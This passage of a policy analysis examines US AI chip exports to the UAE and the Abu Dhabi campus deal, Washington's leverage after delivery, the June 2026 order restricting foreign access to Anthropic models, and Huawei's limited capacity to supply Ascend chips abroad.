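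The UAE's record runs against Sacks's prediction. G42 announced its break with Huawei a month after BIS began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to the UAE. Restriction, together with the prospect of approval, seems to have drawn the company towards the US. This is a single case, and a flat refusal might have had the opposite effect. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) mentions research at the Federal Reserve which found that Chinese firms subject to chip controls turned to suppliers outside the US. Those firms had no hope of a licence for the best chips, and their government was eager to help them switch.

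A documented Chinese offer of similar size, price and delivery date would settle much of this argument, as would evidence of what a country did after the United States turned it down.

### Do American standards spread?

The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American "usage and development standards" will spread with the technology and determine which values prevail. The word "standards" covers several things here. Technical standards, such as file formats and programming interfaces, spread with a product because it will not work without them. Security practices spread if a contract or licence requires them. The host country's law determines what its government may do with AI, and neither a chip nor a cloud contract changes that law by itself.

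CSIS gives the example of Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, a joint effort of G42, Microsoft and OpenAI that handles services such as licence renewals and health care. American companies supply much of the technology, while the Emirati authorities decide how to govern it. CSIS concludes that Washington gives up some influence over standards when it sends the technology abroad. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, makes the related argument that states with AI compute on their territory are better placed to impose their own rules on it.

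The claim is therefore most convincing for security. To get chips, G42 accepted monitoring to American specifications that it is unlikely to have designed for itself. Projects in third countries will be a harder test. G42 has an AI infrastructure deal in Vietnam, and the UAE has committed $1 billion to AI in Africa. If those projects carry the same customer checks and reporting duties without a US licence requiring them, American standards will have spread in a meaningful sense.

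### Gulf money and electricity

A more concrete argument for building abroad is that data centres are hard to power and connect in the United States. They used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023, a share that CSIS expects to triple by 2028, and new sites must wait for permits and grid connections. The Gulf states offer energy, capital and lighter regulation. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) discusses the general case for using allied countries' electricity and argues that global power in information requires secure physical infrastructure as well as software.

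However, Emirati investors can pay for a data centre in Texas, and already own stakes in American AI companies. Only using the UAE's electricity requires sending chips to Abu Dhabi. This increases the total computing capacity in use if American sites have chips in storage that they lack the power to run. If chips are scarcer than power, each one sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for use elsewhere. Waiting times for chips and grid connections would show which is scarcer, and this could change from year to year.

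Even if this argument is right, it does not show that the US gains influence over the UAE. If the US needs the UAE's electricity, that dependence would give the UAE influence over the US.

### What Washington can withhold after delivery

The last claim is that Washington would gain leverage because it could withhold something the host needs. IFP mainly distinguishes cloud services, which an American operator can revoke, from chips the customer owns, which the seller can no longer monitor or control once they cross the border. The times in the table are rough estimates for a customer that had not prepared for a cut-off.

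| What stops | What still works | When it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models over a network | All chips, and any open-weight models | Minutes to hours |
| Accounts with an American cloud company | Only equipment and backups elsewhere | Minutes to days |
| Software updates and technical support | Installed versions, with any security flaws | Weeks for security; a year or more for new features |
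| Spare parts and repairs | Healthy servers, and those rebuilt from broken ones | Months to years |
| New chips | All installed chips | At once for a half-built site; two or three years for a finished one |

Washington cannot take back an installed chip. Nvidia has said its products contain no remote off switch, and a server will keep working as long as it has software and electricity. But installed chips steadily lose value. If new chips do 40 per cent more work per watt each year, roughly the recent trend, a site with the newest chips will do about twice as much work on the same power after two years, and more than five times as much after five. If 5 per cent of the old chips also fail each year and are not replaced, 77 per cent would still be running after five years. The owner could keep running existing models but would have little chance of training competitive new ones.

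Pressure therefore works quickly on rented services and slowly on owned hardware. Slow pressure is of little use in a week-long crisis, but it can be powerful in a negotiation over several years, especially with a customer whose site is mostly unbuilt. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are 4 per cent of the planned campus, so Washington can still refuse nearly all the chips the campus will need.

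G42's dealings with Washington are the best evidence that hosting data centres abroad creates influence. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes a series of concessions, each of which earned the company a temporary permission. After removing Huawei's equipment, G42 agreed to build a system that lets American officials check who uses its clusters. Bloomberg has since reported exploratory talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies, as its licence-free access lasts only until about April 2027.

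These are large concessions, but they all concern the chips: who supplies the equipment, who monitors it and who owns the company. None of them affects the Chinese-run terminal at Khalifa Port or the UAE's trade with China. The record therefore supports the claim that supplying compute gives the supplier control over how the host uses it. Evidence of influence over the UAE's wider foreign policy would have to show that, with a chip licence at stake, the UAE made a decision in another field against its own preference.

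### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 Washington used its fastest lever, control over access to the models themselves, and customers everywhere were affected. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A second letter two weeks later let selected partners use Mythos again. Full access returned after 18 days, when Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to new models for testing, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI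 models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The episode showed that such an order faces few obstacles. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). In Farrell and Newman's terms, the US appeared to have acquired an institution it lacked when they wrote about the internet. The legal basis is uncertain, though. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to treat access to a model as an export, and a customer with employees in Canada has sued.

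*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying "It is never a good idea to have one option". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab said in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Axios that he expects Chinese open models to become an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no country, including China, is close enough to the US in chips or data centres to make Washington hesitate.

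Iwry and Leicht may both be right, but about different layers of the stack, since customers can replace a model much sooner than a supply of advanced chips. The June order is weak evidence of influence in the usual sense, because Washington made no demand of any foreign government and American users lost access too. Europe announced its plan to triple data-centre capacity nine days before the order, so the plan cannot be a reaction to it. Over the next few years, the share of foreign public contracts that still depend on a single American model will be more informative than the speeches.

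### How tightly to hold the lever

Analysts who favour conditional exports want to sell chips widely while keeping some restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of country tiers after the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to strike deals with uncommitted states. It argued that too much control would lose American companies foreign markets, while removing most controls would carry serious risks. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* also pairs restrictions with strategic promotion. An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy site, argues for tying Gulf investment to governance safeguards, but warns that the leverage is fragile unless Washington can enforce compliance.

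The Middle East Institute, by contrast, would designate the Gulf monarchies as trusted AI allies with expedited procedures. This has a good commercial reason, since a company cannot easily borrow for a multi-gigawatt site if its right to buy chips may lapse the next year. But an approval that never expires also ends the bargaining, so a licence that lasts for one generation of chips might be a reasonable compromise. Further concessions from the host country at the next renewals would support the conditional approach, while a search for other suppliers would suggest that Washington had pressed too hard.

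### What the host gains

CSIS describes the relationship as "asymmetric interdependence", in which the Gulf needs American technology and the US comes to rely on the Gulf for rapid expansion. The host gains bargaining power as construction proceeds, because a company can take its money elsewhere before it builds but cannot move the buildings, power lines and cooling systems afterwards. The host also controls the electricity, the permits and the roads to the site. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain in the 1970s, when oil and mining companies found that governments raised their demands once the wells and mines were working.

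A data centre differs from an oil well because its most valuable part, the servers, wears out. If an Emirati government seized the servers, they would age rapidly and it would probably get no more. The host's practical leverage is more likely to come from corporate lobbying. An American company that earns much of its revenue at a site, or serves a large region from it, has reason to lobby in Washington against anything that might endanger its position there.

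Bloomfield and Gordon explain why such lobbying can succeed. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 per cent of American research and development, and technology companies could not risk angering it. By 2024 the government paid for 19 per cent and business for 75 per cent. Their argument is about sales to China, but a company with billions invested in Abu Dhabi would have a similar interest in keeping controls loose.

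Competition among host countries limits their power. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building rival data centres and do not negotiate together, as they sometimes have over oil. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, this weakens the region's position towards technology suppliers. If G42 broke the conditions of its access and Washington still renewed that access on the same terms, it would show that the host has leverage.

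### The objection to moving compute offshore

Some critics object to the location itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that "the countries that host the buildout will shape the future of AI", including who controls it and what values it contains, and wants democracies to lead. American allies are far from that position. By Carnegie's comparison, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

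Defenders of the Gulf projects can answer that the US is by far the largest host, with about 54 per cent of world compute capacity in a Synergy Research Group estimate that Richardson and colleagues cite. They can also argue that the realistic alternative to building in Abu Dhabi is often a delay, since the same Carnegie analysis reports tightening limits on power and permits in the US. CSIS adds that the Gulf will be central to global computing with or without the US, but this is less certain while Washington controls the supply of the best chips.

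The strength of the objection depends on what share of their computing capacity American companies place abroad and what they use it for. The AI Diffusion Rule set a limit of 7 per cent for any one country outside the allied group, so a company that ran all five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi would have needed about 71 gigawatts worldwide. The objection is weak if the site is used to run models for customers in Asia and Africa, because the company could move this work elsewhere. It is serious if American developers train their leading models there and could not move the training elsewhere within a few months.

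### The host as a future competitor

The UAE wants to do more than host data centres. Phenomenal World (2026) observes that earlier technology purchases brought the Gulf states little know-how, and that their deals with the Trump administration are an attempt to change this. G42 already develops models and sells cloud services. The Bismarck Cables, a newsletter, argues that the loosened rules for the UAE will "fund a foreign competitor to America's most important companies". It adds that Washington will lose compute as a favour it could "grant, meter, condition, or withhold".

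The usual reply is that a competitor running on American chips is still a customer, and preferable to one running on Huawei's. That would suit Nvidia, which earns money whichever cloud company wins, but Microsoft or OpenAI might object if G42 used subsidised electricity and licence-free chips to undercut them in Nairobi or Hanoi. The US would then be helping its chipmakers while hurting its cloud and AI companies, and its influence over G42 would depend almost entirely on future chip sales.

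Evidence on this dispute should emerge fairly soon, unlike evidence on some of the others. The split of the Abu Dhabi chips between American tenants and G42's own services will show which business the campus mainly supports. Contracts in third countries will show whether G42 brings in American cloud companies as partners or bids against them.

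## What China offers instead

David Sacks warned that Gulf states without American chips would turn to China. That holds only if Chinese suppliers have something comparable to offer. They have comparable models that anybody can download, but Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, are scarce even in China.

### Huawei's chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It converts each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated processing power.

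| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chips compared below | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers, in quadrillions of operations per second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
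| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's newer chips, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, is the tighter limit in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in its forecast would use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Half of the 1.5 million would use slower memory, so they would be suited mainly to the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the prompt.

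Huawei tries to compensate by wiring more chips together. Nvidia's standard rack links 72, while Huawei planned to ship systems with up to 8,192 by the end of 2026. The numbers are not directly comparable, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed, while traffic between distant Huawei chips shares links that can become congested.

Software has been another obstacle. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chip subsidiary says this barrier has fallen over the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), and DeepSeek has since released tools to help other developers use Ascends. A foreign ministry with a small technical staff would still find Ascends harder to run than Nvidia's chips.

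The comparison is less one-sided on cost. At the prices in the table, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text, so a buyer that only wants to run finished models gives up less by choosing Huawei than a buyer that wants to train them.

### What Ascends do with a megawatt

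Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used Huawei's sales record to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

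Cottier and Bye put Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now lists the site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would lower the figure to about 5.5 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power draw of the site's servers at 170 megawatts, which works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200s draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so it provides about 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt. China has enough electricity to tolerate the difference. The UAE has cheap power too, but if G42 filled the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi with Ascends, it would get only about a third of the computing power that B200s would provide from the same substations.

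Filling those 200 megawatts would take about 130,000 Ascend chips at Horinger's density, or 9 per cent of Huawei's production for 2026. Huawei could supply that many if it made Chinese customers wait. Filling the full five gigawatts would take about 3.3 million chips, more than two years of Huawei's entire output.

### What Huawei has offered abroad

*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 with a couple of thousand processors. It offered its second-best model because it could not make enough of its best, the 910C. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had approached the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and that the UAE had shown no interest. A couple of thousand of Huawei's Ascend processors would need about three megawatts of power. No public report describes a Chinese offer that could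 have replaced the American chips in Abu Dhabi.

The best-documented offer is to Egypt. In August 2026 Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months. The bid included 1,408 of its Ascend 950-series chips for training models and 600 chips, either 950-series or 910Bs, for running them. Together they would match the computing power of a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. The sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips.

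The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo the following week. Other governments will have noticed that a small Huawei bid drew this much American attention. For some, inviting such a bid may be more useful for getting better terms from Washington than for getting Chinese hardware.

Malaysia's case is more awkward for American officials. In September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* calls the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones.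 But *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) adds that the number of chips was unclear and that Malaysia had not announced a supplier. At Horinger's estimated cost per chip, the entire budget would buy fewer than 9,000.

Malaysia could still buy American chips without a licence at the time, because BIS did not require one until November, two months later. The project's stated purpose was to keep national data under Malaysian control, and a government with that aim may prefer Huawei because Washington has no authority over the company. Generous American licensing would not remove this motive, and the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models must have strengthened it.

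Huawei seems unsure whether it wants foreign customers for its AI chips. On 17 September, the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) described the company's global ambitions and named Malaysia and Egypt as markets it was exploring. Four days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put those plans on hold. ServerNews reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, confirmed at the end of the month that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plans to expand abroad for now. Xu said that Huawei supplied a limited number of foreign customers, but gave no figures. The number of Ascend chips in use outside China is therefore unknown and probably small.

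The claim about refused buyers is only now being properly tested. Nvidia stopped shipping chips to Southeast Asia within about a week of the November rule, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). If companies there start installing Ascends in 2027, that will give the claim some support. They may instead wait for licences or rent capacity from American cloud companies, which would suggest Huawei had little to sell them.

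### Clouds, state money and diplomacy

A customer can also rent from a Chinese cloud company. Alibaba has run a data centre in Dubai since 2016, and Huawei opened a group of them in Riyadh in 2023. Like an American export package, a Chinese cloud contract can cover computing power, storage, models and support. Mark Chen, who heads Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, said in June 2026 that the company was considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Using scarce chips in its cloud would be sensible, since many customers can share them and Huawei's engineers can deal with the software. US export rules limit the growth of Chinese clouds abroad that run on American chips.

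China supports its AI exports partly by subsidising developers at home. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, describes leading Chinese AI developers that sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. This support lets them offer models at prices American developers struggle to match. For two decades, Chinese state banks have also lent to foreign buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment, particularly in Africa. Similar loans for Ascend systems would matter in Egypt but make little difference in Abu Dhabi, which has more capital than it can easily invest.

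China is also offering governments a diplomatic forum. In July 2025, three days after President Trump ordered the export programme, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. The proposal appeals to governments that want a say in AI rules without choosing an American supplier, although membership would not supply them with chips.

### Models travel separately from chips

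Chinese companies have been far more successful abroad with open-weight models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Congressional committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use these models and concluded that they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

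The evidence that businesses use Chinese models is detailed but comes mainly from a few companies. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of its Qwen versions summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures greatly understate how widely businesses use these models.

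DoorDash also shows how easily a user can combine suppliers. It gave lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and its research lab found that both Kimi and Anthropic's Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before (Quartz, 2026).

Such combinations work because a model's weights are not tied to one make of chip. Separate software adapts them to the hardware, and the common programs for running open-weight models support Nvidia's chips well. A company in Abu Dhabi could download Qwen and have it answering queries on American hardware the same day, without contacting Alibaba. Running American models on Ascend chips is much harder, because the chips' buyers cannot install the closed ones.

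Developers in Abu Dhabi have already combined a Chinese model with American chips. The first version of K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and a local university released in September 2025, was based on a Qwen model and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Singapore's national AI programme has also used Qwen as the base for a model of Southeast Asian languages. A country that buys American chips may therefore still use Chinese models. The chips may even help those models spread, because computing power is the main expense of using a free model.

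Washington could use chip licences to restrict which models buyers run, and the export programme already bars Chinese models from its packages. But a rule against using Qwen in Abu Dhabi would be hard to defend while Airbnb uses it in the US.

It is less clear how much influence China gains from this. The House chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That is significant work, but much less than rebuilding a telephone network, and Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded model in the meantime. Access to future versions is a stronger concern. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access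 to its most advanced models. Such limits would put users who depend on regular upgrades in much the same position as customers of closed American models.

### How soon could China fill a Gulf order?

In a 2025 report for the Trump administration, obtained by The Wire China, Nvidia argued that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia was seeking permission to sell in China at the time. It did not say when Huawei could meet that demand, and it ignored the performance gap between the two companies' chips. Much of the stockpile also came from a one-off supply. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC in breach of export controls, and used them to keep production going through 2024 and 2025.

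The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by contrast, argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This looks too pessimistic for Huawei's actual production, which on Epoch AI's figures would need to grow thirteenfold to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 level. It is more accurate for what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, since Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times that amount.

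Huawei's next chips will not close the gap with Nvidia quickly. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), but Nvidia is improving its chips faster. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Five gigawatts of Ascends at Horinger's efficiency would provide about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice that annual output. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030, which would make a five-gigawatt Gulf order feasible.

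If this forecast is roughly right, Washington has several years in which it can delay or refuse chips for the Abu Dhabi campus without losing the site to Huawei. The UAE would lose time and Nvidia would lose revenue, but American negotiators could hold out for better security terms. If Nvidia is right, holding out is dangerous because Emirati engineers would spend those years learning to work with Chinese systems. The production figures support the forecast for anything on the scale of the campus.

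China could supply small state projects if it chose to. The 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid are about half a day's production for Huawei, so the Chinese government could have them delivered whenever it thought the political gain was worth annoying a few customers at home. It therefore matters more that the US moves quickly in Egypt or Malaysia than in the UAE.

American policy towards China also affects how many Ascends are available for export. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company held about 95 per cent of the market before the controls. Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's chips, or that Beijing discourages from buying them, buy nearly all the Ascends Huawei makes. The Trump administration has allowed sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China,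 but by the autumn they made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that selling China three million H200s in a year would let it build data centres abroad that compete with American ones. Sales on that scale would also free Ascends for buyers in the Gulf.

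## The Abu Dhabi campus: who builds, who pays and who gets the chips

No Chinese supplier could have supplied enough chips for a five-gigawatt site in 2025, so the UAE had to bargain with Washington. In return for chips, the UAE offered investment in the US, tighter security and a leading role for American companies. The two governments have published only some of the terms. The figure the press quotes most often, 500,000 chips a year, comes from anonymous sources. By 9 December 2026 the campus had two finished buildings, but nobody had reported chips running in them.

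### What the two governments agreed

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, signed the campus agreement in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. Mubadala, whose head signed for the Emirati side, is an investor in G42, the company building the site. The agreement is part of a wider framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

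The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) contains the main published terms. G42 builds the campus and operates it with several American companies. The release gives the site's area as ten square miles (26 square kilometres), while Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) gives 19.2 square kilometres. Only "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" may use the computing power. The release does not define "approved", so G42's own cloud company, Core42, might qualify. The UAE also promised to prevent diversion and to work with the US on checking customers' identities.

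Commerce presents the campus as a base for serving the nearly half of the world's population who live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. The distance matters less than this suggests. A signal in optical fibre travels 3,200 kilometres and back in about 32 milliseconds, and a round trip to Virginia takes somewhat over 100. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice the difference, though someone using live voice translation might. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has spoken of reaching about four billion people, but the company has named no overseas customers for the site, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

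### Who does what

Stargate UAE is the only part of the campus with named partners. It is named after Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion programme of data centres in the US. The partners announced the one-gigawatt project on 22 May 2025, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), a release on the Emirati president's website. G42 builds it through its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner, but the release does not specify its role.

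The release also leaves out who owns the chips. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data-centre directory, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user.

| Part | Owner | Builder or supplier | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campus, 5 GW | Not published | G42 | G42 with several US companies | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
| Stargate UAE buildings, 1 GW | Probably G42 | Khazna, a G42 company | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI, and possibly Oracle's customers |
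| Stargate UAE chips | Probably G42 | Nvidia | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
| Stargate UAE network | Not published | Cisco | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
| Other 4 GW | Not published | G42 | Not announced | Not announced |

If Epoch AI is right about the owner, the Emirati side carries most of the financial risk. G42 would pay Nvidia when the chips arrive and recover the money over several years from OpenAI's payments, while the chips lose value. The partners have not published the length of OpenAI's commitment, so it is unclear how much of that risk G42 has passed on.

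Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the launch that the platform would let every Emirati government agency connect its data to leading AI models. The site may therefore serve the Emirati state as well as foreign customers, even though American companies operate it.

### The reported chip quota

The White House's account of the May agreement does not give a number of chips. The reported figures come from Bloomberg and Reuters, which spoke to people familiar with the talks. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg story, described a deal still under negotiation that would allow 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year to 2027, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres in the UAE. Two days later, a Reuters story in the Malay Mail (2025) gave the same figures and added that the arrangement might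 last until 2030.

By Nvidia's ratings, a GB300 processor is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so one year's quota would equal about 1.25 million H100s. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE a base allocation of 50,000 over three years.

Accounts differ on how the chips are split. Reuters reports that four fifths go to American companies. According to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*, American companies must manage four fifths of the computing power. Chips that G42 owns and Oracle operates would count towards G42's fifth under the first version but towards the American share under the second. Stargate UAE probably divides ownership and operation this way, so the second version would let G42 own far more than 100,000 new chips a year. Neither government has said publicly which version is correct.

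Approvals began slowly. The first licences covered chips for American operators in the UAE but none for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of its reported annual share. The July 2026 rule then let G42 buy without a licence, but only until about April 2027, so its access now depends more on that date than on the quota.

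### What the UAE promised in return

The UAE's investment pledge came before the campus. After G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, met President Trump in the Oval Office in March 2025, the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025).

The pledge averages $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. By comparison, Emirati companies and funds had $35 billion of direct investment in the US in 2023, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE could reach $1.4 trillion more easily by counting share purchases, loans, partners' money and projects it had already planned. A Reuters report in THISDAY's *White House* (2025) noted that the White House had not explained how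 the total would add up and that the UAE had already announced some of the deals. The only entirely new one appeared to be an aluminium smelter in Oklahoma, which the White House later valued at $4 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the pledge.

The $200 billion of deals that President Trump announced in May 2025 are also hard to add up. The White House's list includes a $14.5 billion order for Boeing aircraft, which is a purchase rather than an investment, and a cloud project with Amazon that is forecast to add $181 billion to the UAE's own digital economy by 2033.

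The AI agreement has a more specific condition, that the UAE must "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. This published rule compares capacity, but press reports describe a rule that compares spending, in which the UAE matches each dollar it spends on data centres at home, or in the wider region, with a dollar in the US. A loan that covered a small part of a large American data centre might count for the whole site under the capacity rule, but only the loan itself would count under the spending rule.

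Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE's one gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion. At that price, matching the full five-gigawatt campus in the US would cost about $190 billion, only 14 per cent of the $1.4 trillion pledge.

Some Emirati money has reached American AI, but much of it arrived before the agreement. According to Middle East AI News, MGX had already invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and the American Stargate project by May 2025, and G42 had paid for supercomputers in California, Texas and Minnesota through its partnership with Cerebras. In October 2025 MGX joined BlackRock and other investors in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American company with more than five gigawatts of operating and planned capacity, for about $40 billion. This purchase might satisfy a loose reading of the capacity rule for the entire Abu Dhabi campus, although a change of owner does not by itself add any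 capacity in the United States.

Washington used the condition as leverage. It approved the first chip exports after the UAE had made concrete plans for a matching investment, according to The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE*. Those plans don't show that the UAE has spent the money. The country's trade minister said in July 2026 that it was ahead of schedule on the $1.4 trillion, TNW reported, but checking this would require a list of completed transactions.

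| Term | Basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-gigawatt campus, with G42 as builder | Published | Two buildings complete, for the first 200 MW |
| $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment over ten years | Published | Some money has moved; the UAE says it is ahead of schedule |
| US data centres as large and powerful as those in the UAE | Published | No public tally |
| Dollar-for-dollar matching | Reported | The UAE made plans before the first licences |
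| 500,000 advanced chips a year, to 2027 or 2030 | Reported | First batch delivered by May 2026; total unknown |
| One fifth of the chips for G42 | Reported | Licence for up to 35,000 GB300s, then licence-free access to about April 2027 |

### How many chips the site can hold

Electricity sets an upper limit on the number of chips:

chips = site power ÷ (overhead factor × power per chip)

The overhead factor covers cooling and electrical losses. A factor of 1.3 means the site uses 1.3 watts for each watt that reaches the computing equipment.

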